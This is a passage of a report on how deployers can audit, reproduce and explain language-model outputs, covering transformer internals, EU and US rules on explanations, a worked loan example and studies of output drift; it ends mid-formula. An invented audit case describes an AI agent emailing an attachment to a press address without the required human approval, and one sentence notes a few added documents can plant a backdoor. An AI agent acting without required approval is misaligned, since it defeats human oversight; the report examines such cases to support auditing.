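# Auditing and debugging small and large language models: what interpretability methods can and cannot offer deployers

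## What it means to inspect, explain and audit a language model

A language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next piece of text in a passage. Chatbots, document summarisers and software agents all work by repeating this calculation many times. Interpretability research is the study of what such networks learn and why they behave as they do. Auditing is the much older practice of checking claims about an organisation or a system against evidence. An organisation that uses a model in its work, such as a bank or hospital, is the deployer, and the one that built or supplies the model is the provider. Deployers need both interpretability and auditing, because when an output is wrong, someone has to find out why, correct the fault, and satisfy an outsider that the correction worked.

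Deployers often hear that smaller models are easier to inspect, explain and audit because they have fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. "I'd rather try to understand a million parameters than a billion parameters," Brenden Lake, a computational cognitive scientist at New York University, said in late 2023 in Scientific American's *When It Comes to AI Models, Bigger Isn't Always Better*. The article itself was more cautious, saying that cause and effect are easier to establish in a small model, "though often still difficult". In 2025 Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?* suggested, in the reporter's words, that the reasoning of small models "might be more transparent". Leshem Choshen of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, whom the article quotes next, made a different point: "Small models allow researchers to experiment with lower stakes."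 A model that suits such experiments can still be hard to explain.

Guides for buyers tend to omit the hedges. TechTarget's *SLM vs. LLM*, a guide for data managers, states without qualification that the narrow scope of small models helps with "transparency, monitoring and auditability". Whether that is right depends on what a model contains and what each of those terms requires.

### From text to the next token

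Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. An attention module moves information between positions in the text. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

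$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Here *h* is the residual stream, the running list of numbers at every position. Each part of the model adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original embeddings plus the outputs of all earlier parts. This lets a researcher ask how much one part contributed to a result.

An attention module contains several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream by three matrices of parameters to get a query, a key and a value for every token. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, give the rest of the calculation as

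$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where *d* is the length of each query. The head scores every query against the keys, the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and the output at each position is a mix of the values in those proportions. In "The claimant missed the deadline, so her appeal", a head might give "claimant" most of the weight at the position of "her", and so carry information about the claimant forward.

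The MLP expands the list at one position into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value on a given token is its activation. "Activation" also refers to any other number the model computes while processing a text. Unlike parameters, activations change with every token.

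After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token.

Even a small language model has too many parameters for anyone to understand it by reading them one at a time. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes a model with 1.61 billion parameters, 1.08 billion of them outside the embeddings, and 16 query heads in each attention module.

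### Features, superposition and circuits

Many neurons are hard to label with a single concept, even though the neuron seems like the natural unit to study. They have high activations for several concepts that seem unrelated. A researcher could fairly label a neuron "blue" if it had a high activation on the word "blue" and almost none elsewhere, and if raising or lowering that activation shifted the output towards or away from blue things.

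Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the activations, usually spread over many neurons, that each appear to stand for one concept. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing a feature change the behaviour connected with its concept. Researchers have found one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, though the same model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has located.

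Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. This would explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated features, but such neurons can also arise when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own. If the hypothesis is right, parameter count is a poor guide to how easily a model can be interpreted, because a small model also has fewer dimensions for keeping its features apart.

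A circuit is a set of connected parts, such as attention heads, MLPs or features, that together produce one behaviour. In the best-known example, the induction circuit, two heads together continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

### Four properties

A model is *inspectable* when someone can read every parameter and every activation. Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, have open weights, so anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own hardware and record the activation of any neuron on any token. A customer who uses a closed model through an API, a connection to the provider's servers, usually sees only the input and output text.

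*Explainable* has a looser meaning. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute, defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, and adds that large language models are often difficult to explain. Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish it from interpretability in the traditional sense, which applies to models a person can follow without further tools, such as a small decision tree. A transformer with a billion parameters is far outside that class. A deployer can still get an explanation of a single output, such as a score for each word in an insurance claim showing how strongly it pushed the model towards "reject", but the explanation may be wrong. Barez and colleagues point out that different scoring methods can give substantially different accounts of the same prediction. An explanation therefore also needs to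 be faithful, meaning that it matches what actually caused the output.

A computation is *reproducible* when someone else can run it and get the same result. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this from determinism, which only requires the same result on the same machine in the same environment. The two differ because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips add long sums in different orders, so two runs that follow the same training recipe on different chips end with slightly different parameters.

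The training run for OPEN-1B avoided that problem. Its developers fixed the order of every sum and of every batch of training data, used a random number generator that gives the same numbers on any hardware, and published a digital fingerprint of each training step. Anyone can replay a step on a single ordinary machine and compare the result bit for bit. However, training ran at about a fifth of the speed of optimised software. The team had the resources to train on only about a tenth as much text as was used for a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, and OPEN-1B does worse than that model on benchmarks.

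A system is *auditable* when an independent person can check a stated claim about it against evidence, to a set standard. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, stress that this can hold whether or not the system is transparent or explainable, although both help. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns the idea into a test that a claim has to pass before anyone looks at a record. The claim must specify:

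- the policy, and which version of it applies
- the actions and the period the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, who writes them, and whether an auditor can obtain them
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" is too vague to audit. If a claim is well specified, an auditor can find it supported, contradicted or, if a necessary record is missing, undecidable. The title of the OPEN-1B paper calls its training run "fully auditable", which by this test covers one claim, that the developers trained the model as they declared. A claim that the model is accurate or fair enough for a particular job needs separate evidence.

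### Every number readable, and still no audit

Zhao gives an invented example in which a firm uses an AI agent to summarise and email documents, and tells clients that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Before each email was sent, a signed-in person must have approved a permission naming the recipient and the exact file. The relevant records are the agent's own log, the log of the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

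On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window. The gateway recorded the delivery, but the permission server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that email contradicts the claim. The server's log for the hour of another email was lost in a storage migration, so we can't determine whether that email also contradicts the claim.

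Suppose the agent ran on an open-weights model and the firm had saved every activation. An auditor could read them all and still not know whether anyone approved the second email, because any approval would have happened outside the model. With a closed model, the auditor could use the three logs to settle the claim just as well. In this case, the audit depends on records the firm keeps outside the model.

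Claims about the model itself can fail for a similar reason. A provider may state that no confidential records went into training, but inspecting the parameters will not reliably show whether that is true. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, gave DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open weights. On average, developers of open-weights models still scored higher than developers of closed ones.

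Publishing the training data and recipe helps an auditor but does not make a full audit possible. Donaghy and colleagues argue that even rerunning the training on the same data produces slightly different parameters, so a mismatch cannot show whether someone secretly added data. A few added documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

### What else changes when a model gets smaller

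Small and large models that are compared with each other rarely differ only in size. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Study* (2025) reports a 38% relative gain in accuracy for small models in legal and regulatory work, but those models were also specialised, fine-tuned on proprietary data and hosted on controlled infrastructure. The result may be a good reason to buy a small model with all of these features, but it does not show how much of the gain came from the model's size.

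Lake was talking about parameter count, which affects how many parts there are to study and how much each experiment costs. Deployers cannot find out the parameter count of many closed models. Amazon, Google, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero in the part of the Stanford CRFM index that covers basic model information, including size.

Inspection depends first on access to the weights, which is a separate matter from model size. An 8-billion-parameter model behind an API is less inspectable than a 70-billion-parameter model on the deployer's own machines. API access was the most common form of release among the models Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2025, according to Help Net Security's report on the index, *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Size still matters indirectly, because a small model runs on cheaper hardware and more organisations can host it themselves.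 Jonathan Chang, a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College, told TechTarget that running small models locally can improve reproducibility. This benefit comes from controlling the machine and the model version, so a deployer with enough hardware can also get it with a 70-billion-parameter model.

Two models of equal size can also differ in how they were built. Some researchers train models with most connections or activations forced to zero, so that each computation involves fewer parts. Barez and colleagues say that designers can constrain superposition this way. Developers also differ in how much of the training process they disclose. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) lists Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families released with their data, training code and intermediate versions. Marin, another project that publishes its data and recipe,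 includes a 32-billion-parameter model. An auditor can learn more about how that model was trained than about the training of a 3-billion-parameter model whose provider keeps the data private.

The breadth of the task also affects how easy a model is to evaluate. Dimitris Korres of FTI Consulting told TechTarget that small models are easier to evaluate because organisations often give them narrowly defined work. A model that sorts invoices into twelve categories can make only a few kinds of error, and a deployer can test for each of them. The same is true of a very large model given the same task.

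### Where "small" ends

There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from Nvidia researchers, calls a model small if it runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. *Less Is More* (2026), on models for mobile phones, puts the usual limit at 3 billion. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) notes that the boundary "is not standardized" and cites work on models from 30 million to 5 billion parameters. Two findings about "small" models can therefore concern systems that differ in size by a factor of more than 100.

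In this report, a small model has up to about 10 billion parameters, a mid-sized model has 10 to 100 billion, and a large model has more than 100 billion. Other sources use different cutoffs; TechTarget, for example, counts models with tens of billions of parameters as large. The million and billion parameters in Lake's remark are both small by this report's definition, so the remark does not cover the range facing a deployer who is choosing between 8 billion and 400 billion.

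## What regulators and auditors ask a deployer to show

A lender must provide nearly the same evidence whether its model has 8 billion parameters or 400 billion. European and American laws require reasons for individual decisions, and supervisors also expect records, tests and human oversight. None of the rules discussed below requires a deployer to trace an output through a model's neurons or exempts it from a duty because its model is small.

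### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. For stand-alone software, the classification depends on use. Annex III of the act lists the uses, which include judging people's creditworthiness and screening job applicants. Four articles matter most to the deployer of such a system:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
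- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, which includes interpreting an output correctly, overriding it and stopping the system.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

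None of the four applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems that fall under EU product safety law, such as some medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. According to National Law Review, the delayed uses include credit assessment.

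If a type of system is on the EU market before the new date, its operators have no extra obligations unless its design changes significantly. A deployer that relies on this exemption therefore needs a record of every change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, people significantly affected by a decision that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output have a right to an explanation. They can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, the European Commission's online copy of the current text). BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision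 effectively.

It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. The amended timetable, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, postpones only parts of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests it took effect on 2 August 2026 with the rest of the act. However, the postponed parts include the rules that define a high-risk system, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole act. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a law firm's overview of what started that day, does not mention Article 86. A cautious deployer would prepare now to answer requests under Article 86.

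### The GDPR and the meaning of "meaningful information"

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018 and already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them if they are necessary for a contract, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

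The leading ruling on that phrase is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the EU's Court of Justice. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her, however, suggested very good credit.

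A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and a list of scores from the same calculation covering a year. The Court of Justice held instead that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used, however complex the calculation is. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court of Justice added that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

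By this standard, a file containing every activation from a language model's run would fail as an explanation to a customer. The explanation must also accurately describe what the company "actually applied". If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment of CK differed from the one it had disclosed, the company had to explain the difference. This is a problem for any deployer that asks a language model to explain its own output, because the reasons the model gives may not reflect how it produced that output.

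### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, entitle people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It can give the reasons for a denial in that notice or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them.

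Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender's reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and must include every principal reason. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant cannot see how that factor relates to creditworthiness, but it need not explain how or why the factor counted against them. For example, it can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. American applicants can therefore get less explanation than CK was entitled to, although the reasons they get must be just as accurate.

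The CFPB once stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders owed specific reasons for a refusal even when a complex algorithm prevented them from identifying those reasons accurately. Its *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a reason picked from the checklist on the bureau's sample form was enough only if it was specific and was a principal reason for the refusal.

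The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It gave general reasons, including a wish to reduce compliance burdens, and did not single out either circular's reading of the law. Compliance guides that cite the circulars as current are out of date, but the duty to give accurate reasons comes from ECOA and Regulation B, which remain in force.

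The bureau has since changed Regulation B. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the version in force since 21 July 2026 drops the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it disadvantaged a protected group. The other main changes concern discouraging applicants and special-purpose credit programmes. Lenders must still give reasons, but they now face less pressure under ECOA to test for unequal results between groups. A court challenge is under way, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that briefing will run into January 2027.

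### Bank supervision

Bank supervisors are concerned with model risk, the chance that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because it relied on a model. From 2011, the US guidance on model risk was a letter called SR 11-7, which many articles about AI in banking still cite. On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

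The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not binding, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it.

Banks that use language models still have obligations. The agencies expect each bank to use its own risk management and governance practices to decide what controls to place on tools outside the guidance. Supervisors can act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. ECOA applies whatever kind of model a lender uses.

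The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI but does not define "generative", so it is hard to tell where the exclusion ends. A language model that drafts letters is clearly excluded, but one adapted to return only a probability of default may be covered. The agencies planned a separate request for information on AI models, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*.

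For the models it does cover, the guidance describes validation in three parts. A bank assesses whether the design and assumptions are sound, compares the outputs with what later happened, and keeps monitoring the model as products and markets change. Where theory offers little help in judging the design, the bank can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. The agencies also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get the model changed. A bank could still apply the same checks to a language model, and without them it would have little to show a supervisor.

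British supervisors have not made the same exclusion. The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements. It sets out principles for classifying, governing, developing and independently validating models. The regulator expects banks to hold models they buy to the same standards as their own. When a bank rates the complexity of an AI model, it may consider how interpretable and explainable the model is.

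Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, explicitly covers AI and machine learning. It applies to insurers as well as banks and takes effect on 1 May 2027.

International bodies have issued non-binding advice. The Financial Stability Institute paper that defines explainability also discusses whether supervisors should accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, advised firms in 2021 to test and monitor their algorithms continuously and to understand how much they depend on outside suppliers.

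### The evidence behind each demand

These texts use different language, but most of what they require of a deployer falls under five headings.

| Demand | Where it comes from | Evidence that would meet it | Does it need the model's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for one decision | GDPR Article 15, Regulation B, AI Act Article 86 | The factors that actually led to the decision, in plain words, and the personal data behind them | No, if a separate scorecard decides. If the language model decides, changing the input and rerunning it gives some evidence, and internals may add more |
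| Repeatability | AI Act Article 12 requires logs from December 2027; elsewhere it is a practical need | The saved input, output, settings and model version, and a rerun with the same result | No, but the deployer must still be able to run that version |
| Validation | US guidance of 2026 for models in scope, SS1/23, E-23 from May 2027 | Tests on unseen cases, comparison with real outcomes, known limitations, independent review | Usually not; interpretability measures are one option |
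| Change control | AI Act exemption for older systems, US guidance, SS1/23 | A version history, approval of each change, tests before and after | No, but the provider must disclose its own changes |
| Oversight | GDPR Article 22, AI Act Articles 14 and 26 from December 2027 | Named reviewers with power to overrule the system, and records of when they did | No |

Repeatability has the weakest legal basis. None of the texts discussed here requires a language model to give the same output for the same input. But a deployer that cannot reproduce a disputed output will struggle to explain it or to show that a repair worked.

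### Whether size or mechanism matters in law

None of these texts requires a mechanistic account, meaning an explanation of which neurons, features or circuits produced an output. The US guidance comes closest because it mentions interpretability measures, but only as one option among several. That term could also mean something much simpler, such as a ranking of inputs by their influence.

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity and that complex models should be tested more rigorously. A bank could argue that a smaller model is less complex and so needs less testing, but the guidance does not measure complexity in parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter transformer is still very complex compared with a conventional credit scorecard.

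The guidance also tells banks to weigh a model's materiality, which depends on its purpose and how much business it affects. On that basis, an 8-billion-parameter model that approves mortgages would need closer scrutiny than a 400-billion-parameter model that summarises internal meetings.

The AI Act refers to size in its rules for companies that supply general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it lists the number of parameters among the criteria for designating other models. The extra duties for these models fall on the provider, and a bank does not acquire them just by using such a model.

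A company that wants lighter obligations under the AI Act would do better to narrow what its system does than to choose a smaller model. Under Article 6, a system with a use listed in Annex III can avoid being classed as high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk. This exception never covers systems that profile people, so most credit scoring systems don't qualify.

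### One refused loan

Suppose an online lender uses an 8-billion-parameter open-weights model to read a year of each applicant's bank transactions and label them as salary, rent, loan repayments and so on. A conventional scorecard then converts the totals for each category into points, and no person reviews the result. Applicants need 80 points to pass, and one applicant gets 57.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants at or just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
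|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| Regularity of income | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Overdrafts | 19 | 18 | none |
| Length of residence | 15 | 14 | none |

The language model mislabelled the applicant's transfers of €500 a month into a savings account as loan repayments. The scorecard therefore counted repayments of €650 a month instead of €150. With the right figure, the applicant would have earned 30 points for debt payments and passed with a total of 81.

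The applicant needs a reason that lets them spot the mistake. An American lender with the same scorecard could pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, a method the CFPB accepts. The notice would then list debt payments and regularity of income as the reasons. Both are accurate because the scorecard used those factors, but the notice would not have to include the incorrect figure of €650.

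In the EU, the lender could tell the applicant that it would have approved the application if repayments had been €150 a month instead of €650. The CJEU suggested that this kind of answer might be enough, and here it also reveals the error. The applicant can ask to see the underlying data, have it corrected and contest the refusal.

The *validator*, who checks the model for the lender, needs to know how often this happens. That requires a sample of transactions labelled by hand, error rates for each type of transaction, and an estimate of how many decisions the errors changed. The validator should also rerun this applicant's file to see whether the mistake recurs. None of this requires reading activations, though they might help an engineer find out why the model confuses savings with debt, which could matter for the repair.

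The *supervisor* is more interested in whether the lender controls its models. Useful evidence would include the validation report, the monitoring that should have caught the error, the number of other applicants the error affected, and test results from before and after the fix. The supervisor may want this case as an example, but a good explanation of one refusal does not show that the lender's process works.

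A lender might instead drop the scorecard and have the language model read the whole file and answer "approve" or "decline". The law would still require the actual reasons, but the lender would no longer have points to work them out from. It could change one fact at a time and rerun the file to see whether the answer changes. This gives evidence about which facts mattered, but the evidence is hard to interpret when several facts matter in combination. Access to the model's internals could be most useful here, as a check on reasons the lender has found by other means.

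Removing the scorecard affects the explanation much more than changing the model's size would. With the scorecard in place, the lender could replace the 8-billion-parameter model with a 400-billion-parameter one and calculate the reasons the same way.

If an applicant's score falls in a borderline range and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons a US lender gives must come from both the scorecard and the officer's assessment. The lender therefore has to record what the officer considered as well as what the software calculated.

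### When the provider holds the evidence

A lender that uses a closed model through an API has the same duties but much less of the evidence. Regulation B requires the creditor to give reasons, and Article 86 of the AI Act requires the deployer to do so, but the provider has the weights, the training data and the record of updates. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies acknowledge that a vendor might not share its code, data or methods, but still expect banks to validate the vendor models that the guidance covers and to monitor their results.

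EU data protection law sometimes puts the duty on the supplier instead. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the Court of Justice's earlier SCHUFA ruling (2023), which held that calculating a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. CK therefore sought her explanation from Dun & Bradstreet rather than the phone operator.

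A company that only supplies a language model is usually in a different position, because the lender decides how to use the applicant's data and runs the assessment. American lenders cannot pass on the duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when they buy a finished score. According to the CFPB, disclosing the key factors behind a credit score does not satisfy this separate duty.

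Providers often refuse access, citing trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company cannot use this as a blanket reason to withhold an explanation under the GDPR. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the individual may see. If the relevant records are on the provider's servers, a lender needs a contract that obliges the provider to produce them.

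The AI Act will help with some of this. Since August 2025, it has required providers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build systems on them. Formal enforcement began in August 2026, according to Reed Smith. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

From December 2027, Article 25 will also treat a deployer as the provider of a high-risk system if it repurposes a general-purpose model for a high-risk use such as credit scoring. The bank would then have to produce the technical documentation and carry out the risk management that the act requires of providers. The same article requires a written agreement with suppliers on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply, though it exempts some free and open-source components.

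Until then, a deployer has to negotiate for most of this itself. The contract should fix the model version, require notice before the provider changes or retires it, and let the deployer rerun old cases for as long as a customer could dispute them. It should also specify which records the provider keeps and how an auditor or authority can get them. With open weights, the deployer can keep the same version by storing a copy, but it would still have to log its inputs, outputs and settings.

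## Reproducing a wrong output

Before anyone can explain or repair a wrong output, the deployer has to check whether it recurs. The lender's model, for example, labelled transfers to a savings account as loan repayments. If it does this every time it processes the file, an engineer has a consistent error to study. If it does this in only one run out of fifty, the engineer first has to find out what was different about that run. Researchers call this variation in the output for an unchanged input *output drift*.

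### Recovering the original run

The lender starts by rebuilding what the model received and the conditions it ran under. That takes five things:

- the exact prompt, including the instructions that the lender's software wrapped around the customer's data
- any documents the system retrieved and added to the prompt, in their original order
- the model version
- the decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token
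- the serving software that ran the model, with its version and the hardware.

The second item matters because many systems search a document collection and paste the best passages into the prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. If two passages have equal relevance scores, their order can change between runs. In the IBM study *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) prevent this with fixed tie-breaking rules. They also save the version of the document collection and the origin of each passage, since the documents may have changed by the time someone asks about an output.

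The lender has to save all this when the model runs. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the complaint arrives months later, the bank needs to know which model version and prompt template were in use, who had approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations those facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and emails. The paper proposes a single log in which any later edit is detectable, and it treats prompts, retrieval indexes and safety rules as versioned items, like the model.

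The log should contain what the software actually sent. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, reports that his logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's Claude models, but the request had omitted the setting, so the provider's default applied. When his software could not find a decision in a model's text, it also inserted a default one without marking it in the logs. Keeping the raw output would have exposed these inserted decisions. A digital fingerprint of the output would not have been enough, because it can reveal that a value changed but not what the value was.

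A model name such as "latest" may also point to different weights next month. *Version pinning* ties a system to one dated version or stored copy of the model. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, used a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to extract injuries from insurance claims. They also stored every raw output, because a rerun might give a different one.

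### Finding the faulty part

Next, the lender reruns the saved prompt many times with the saved passages and settings, and counts how many outputs are identical. If the system calls tools, such as a database lookup, the first reruns should use the saved responses, because a live lookup may return new data, and a changed answer would then be little evidence about the model. The engineer then changes one thing at a time.

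| Result of the reruns | Likely source of the fault | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer every time, although the prompt held the right information | Model or instructions | Reword the instructions, or try another model |
| Same wrong answer, and the retrieved passages were missing or wrong | Retrieval | Supply the right passage and rerun |
| Raw output correct, recorded decision wrong | Software that reads the output | Run that software again on the saved text |
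| Wrong answer in some runs only | Random sampling, or a near-tie between two tokens | Rerun requests one at a time, then under normal load |
| Wrong answer on one server only | Serving software or hardware | Compare with a reference installation |

Faults in serving are easy to mistake for faults in the model. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a case from September 2025 in which Anthropic traced odd outputs from Claude to a wrongly compiled sampling program that failed only at certain batch sizes. Willison (2025) describes how GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, got different scores on a mathematics benchmark depending on which company hosted it. Some hosts then fixed their software, and the benchmark's publisher updated the results. Inspecting the model's weights would not have revealed the cause in either case.

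### Why the same input gives different outputs

Some variation is deliberate. The *temperature* setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, which should remove all randomness, but in practice outputs still vary.

The underlying reason is rounding, because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, as the OPEN-1B developers' work showed for training. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows why it is inadequate to explain drift, as is common, by the unpredictable order in which the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, but multiplying one row alone gives a different result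 from multiplying it in a batch of 2,048 rows.

Servers combine requests from many users into batches to save time. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called *kernels*, add numbers in an order that depends partly on batch size, and batch size depends on how busy the server is. A customer's answer can therefore change because other people sent requests at the same moment.

Usually the rounding difference has no visible effect, because one token is much more likely than the rest. When two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, first one at a time and then in batches under load. In the requests they plotted, the two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they had almost nothing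 in common.

*Mixture-of-experts* models can enlarge small numerical differences. Each layer contains many alternative MLPs, the "experts", and a router selects a few of them for each token. A tiny numerical change can make the router select a different expert. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measured this effect by storing two such models at lower precision. With parameters stored in 8 bits, routing changes accounted for 48–66% of the changed decisions. At 4 bits, a much larger disturbance, they accounted for only 7–15%. Batch effects are also small disturbances, so the 8-bit result is probably the better guide to them, although the experiment did not vary batch size.

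*Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) found no variation in accuracy at temperature zero in mixture-of-experts models or in ordinary ones, which have no router. The outputs could still have varied between runs, since differently worded answers can get the same score.

### Five models on financial tasks

The strongest evidence that small models repeat themselves better comes from Khatchadourian and Franco's IBM study of November 2025. It tested five models on three tasks:

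- answering questions about the 2024 annual filings of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, with citations
- writing short client summaries in a fixed format with a compulsory disclaimer
- turning a question into SQL, the language of database queries.

Each model did each task 16 times at temperature zero and 16 times at 0.2, which makes 480 runs. Two outputs counted as identical only if every character matched. The results at temperature zero were:

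| Model | Parameters | Questions on filings | Client summaries | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | "40B+" in the study | 56% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Consistency also depended on the task. At temperature 0.2, all the models except GPT-OSS-120B still produced identical SQL every time, but Qwen's agreement on the filings fell to 56%. Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that models of 7 to 8 billion parameters suit all regulated tasks and label the 120-billion-parameter model "non-compliant". None of the laws discussed in the previous section sets such a standard.

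Sixteen runs are enough to detect a large difference but not to establish perfect repeatability. The study uses the Wilson interval, a range of true rates compatible with a result. For an observed share *p̂* in *n* runs, its limits are

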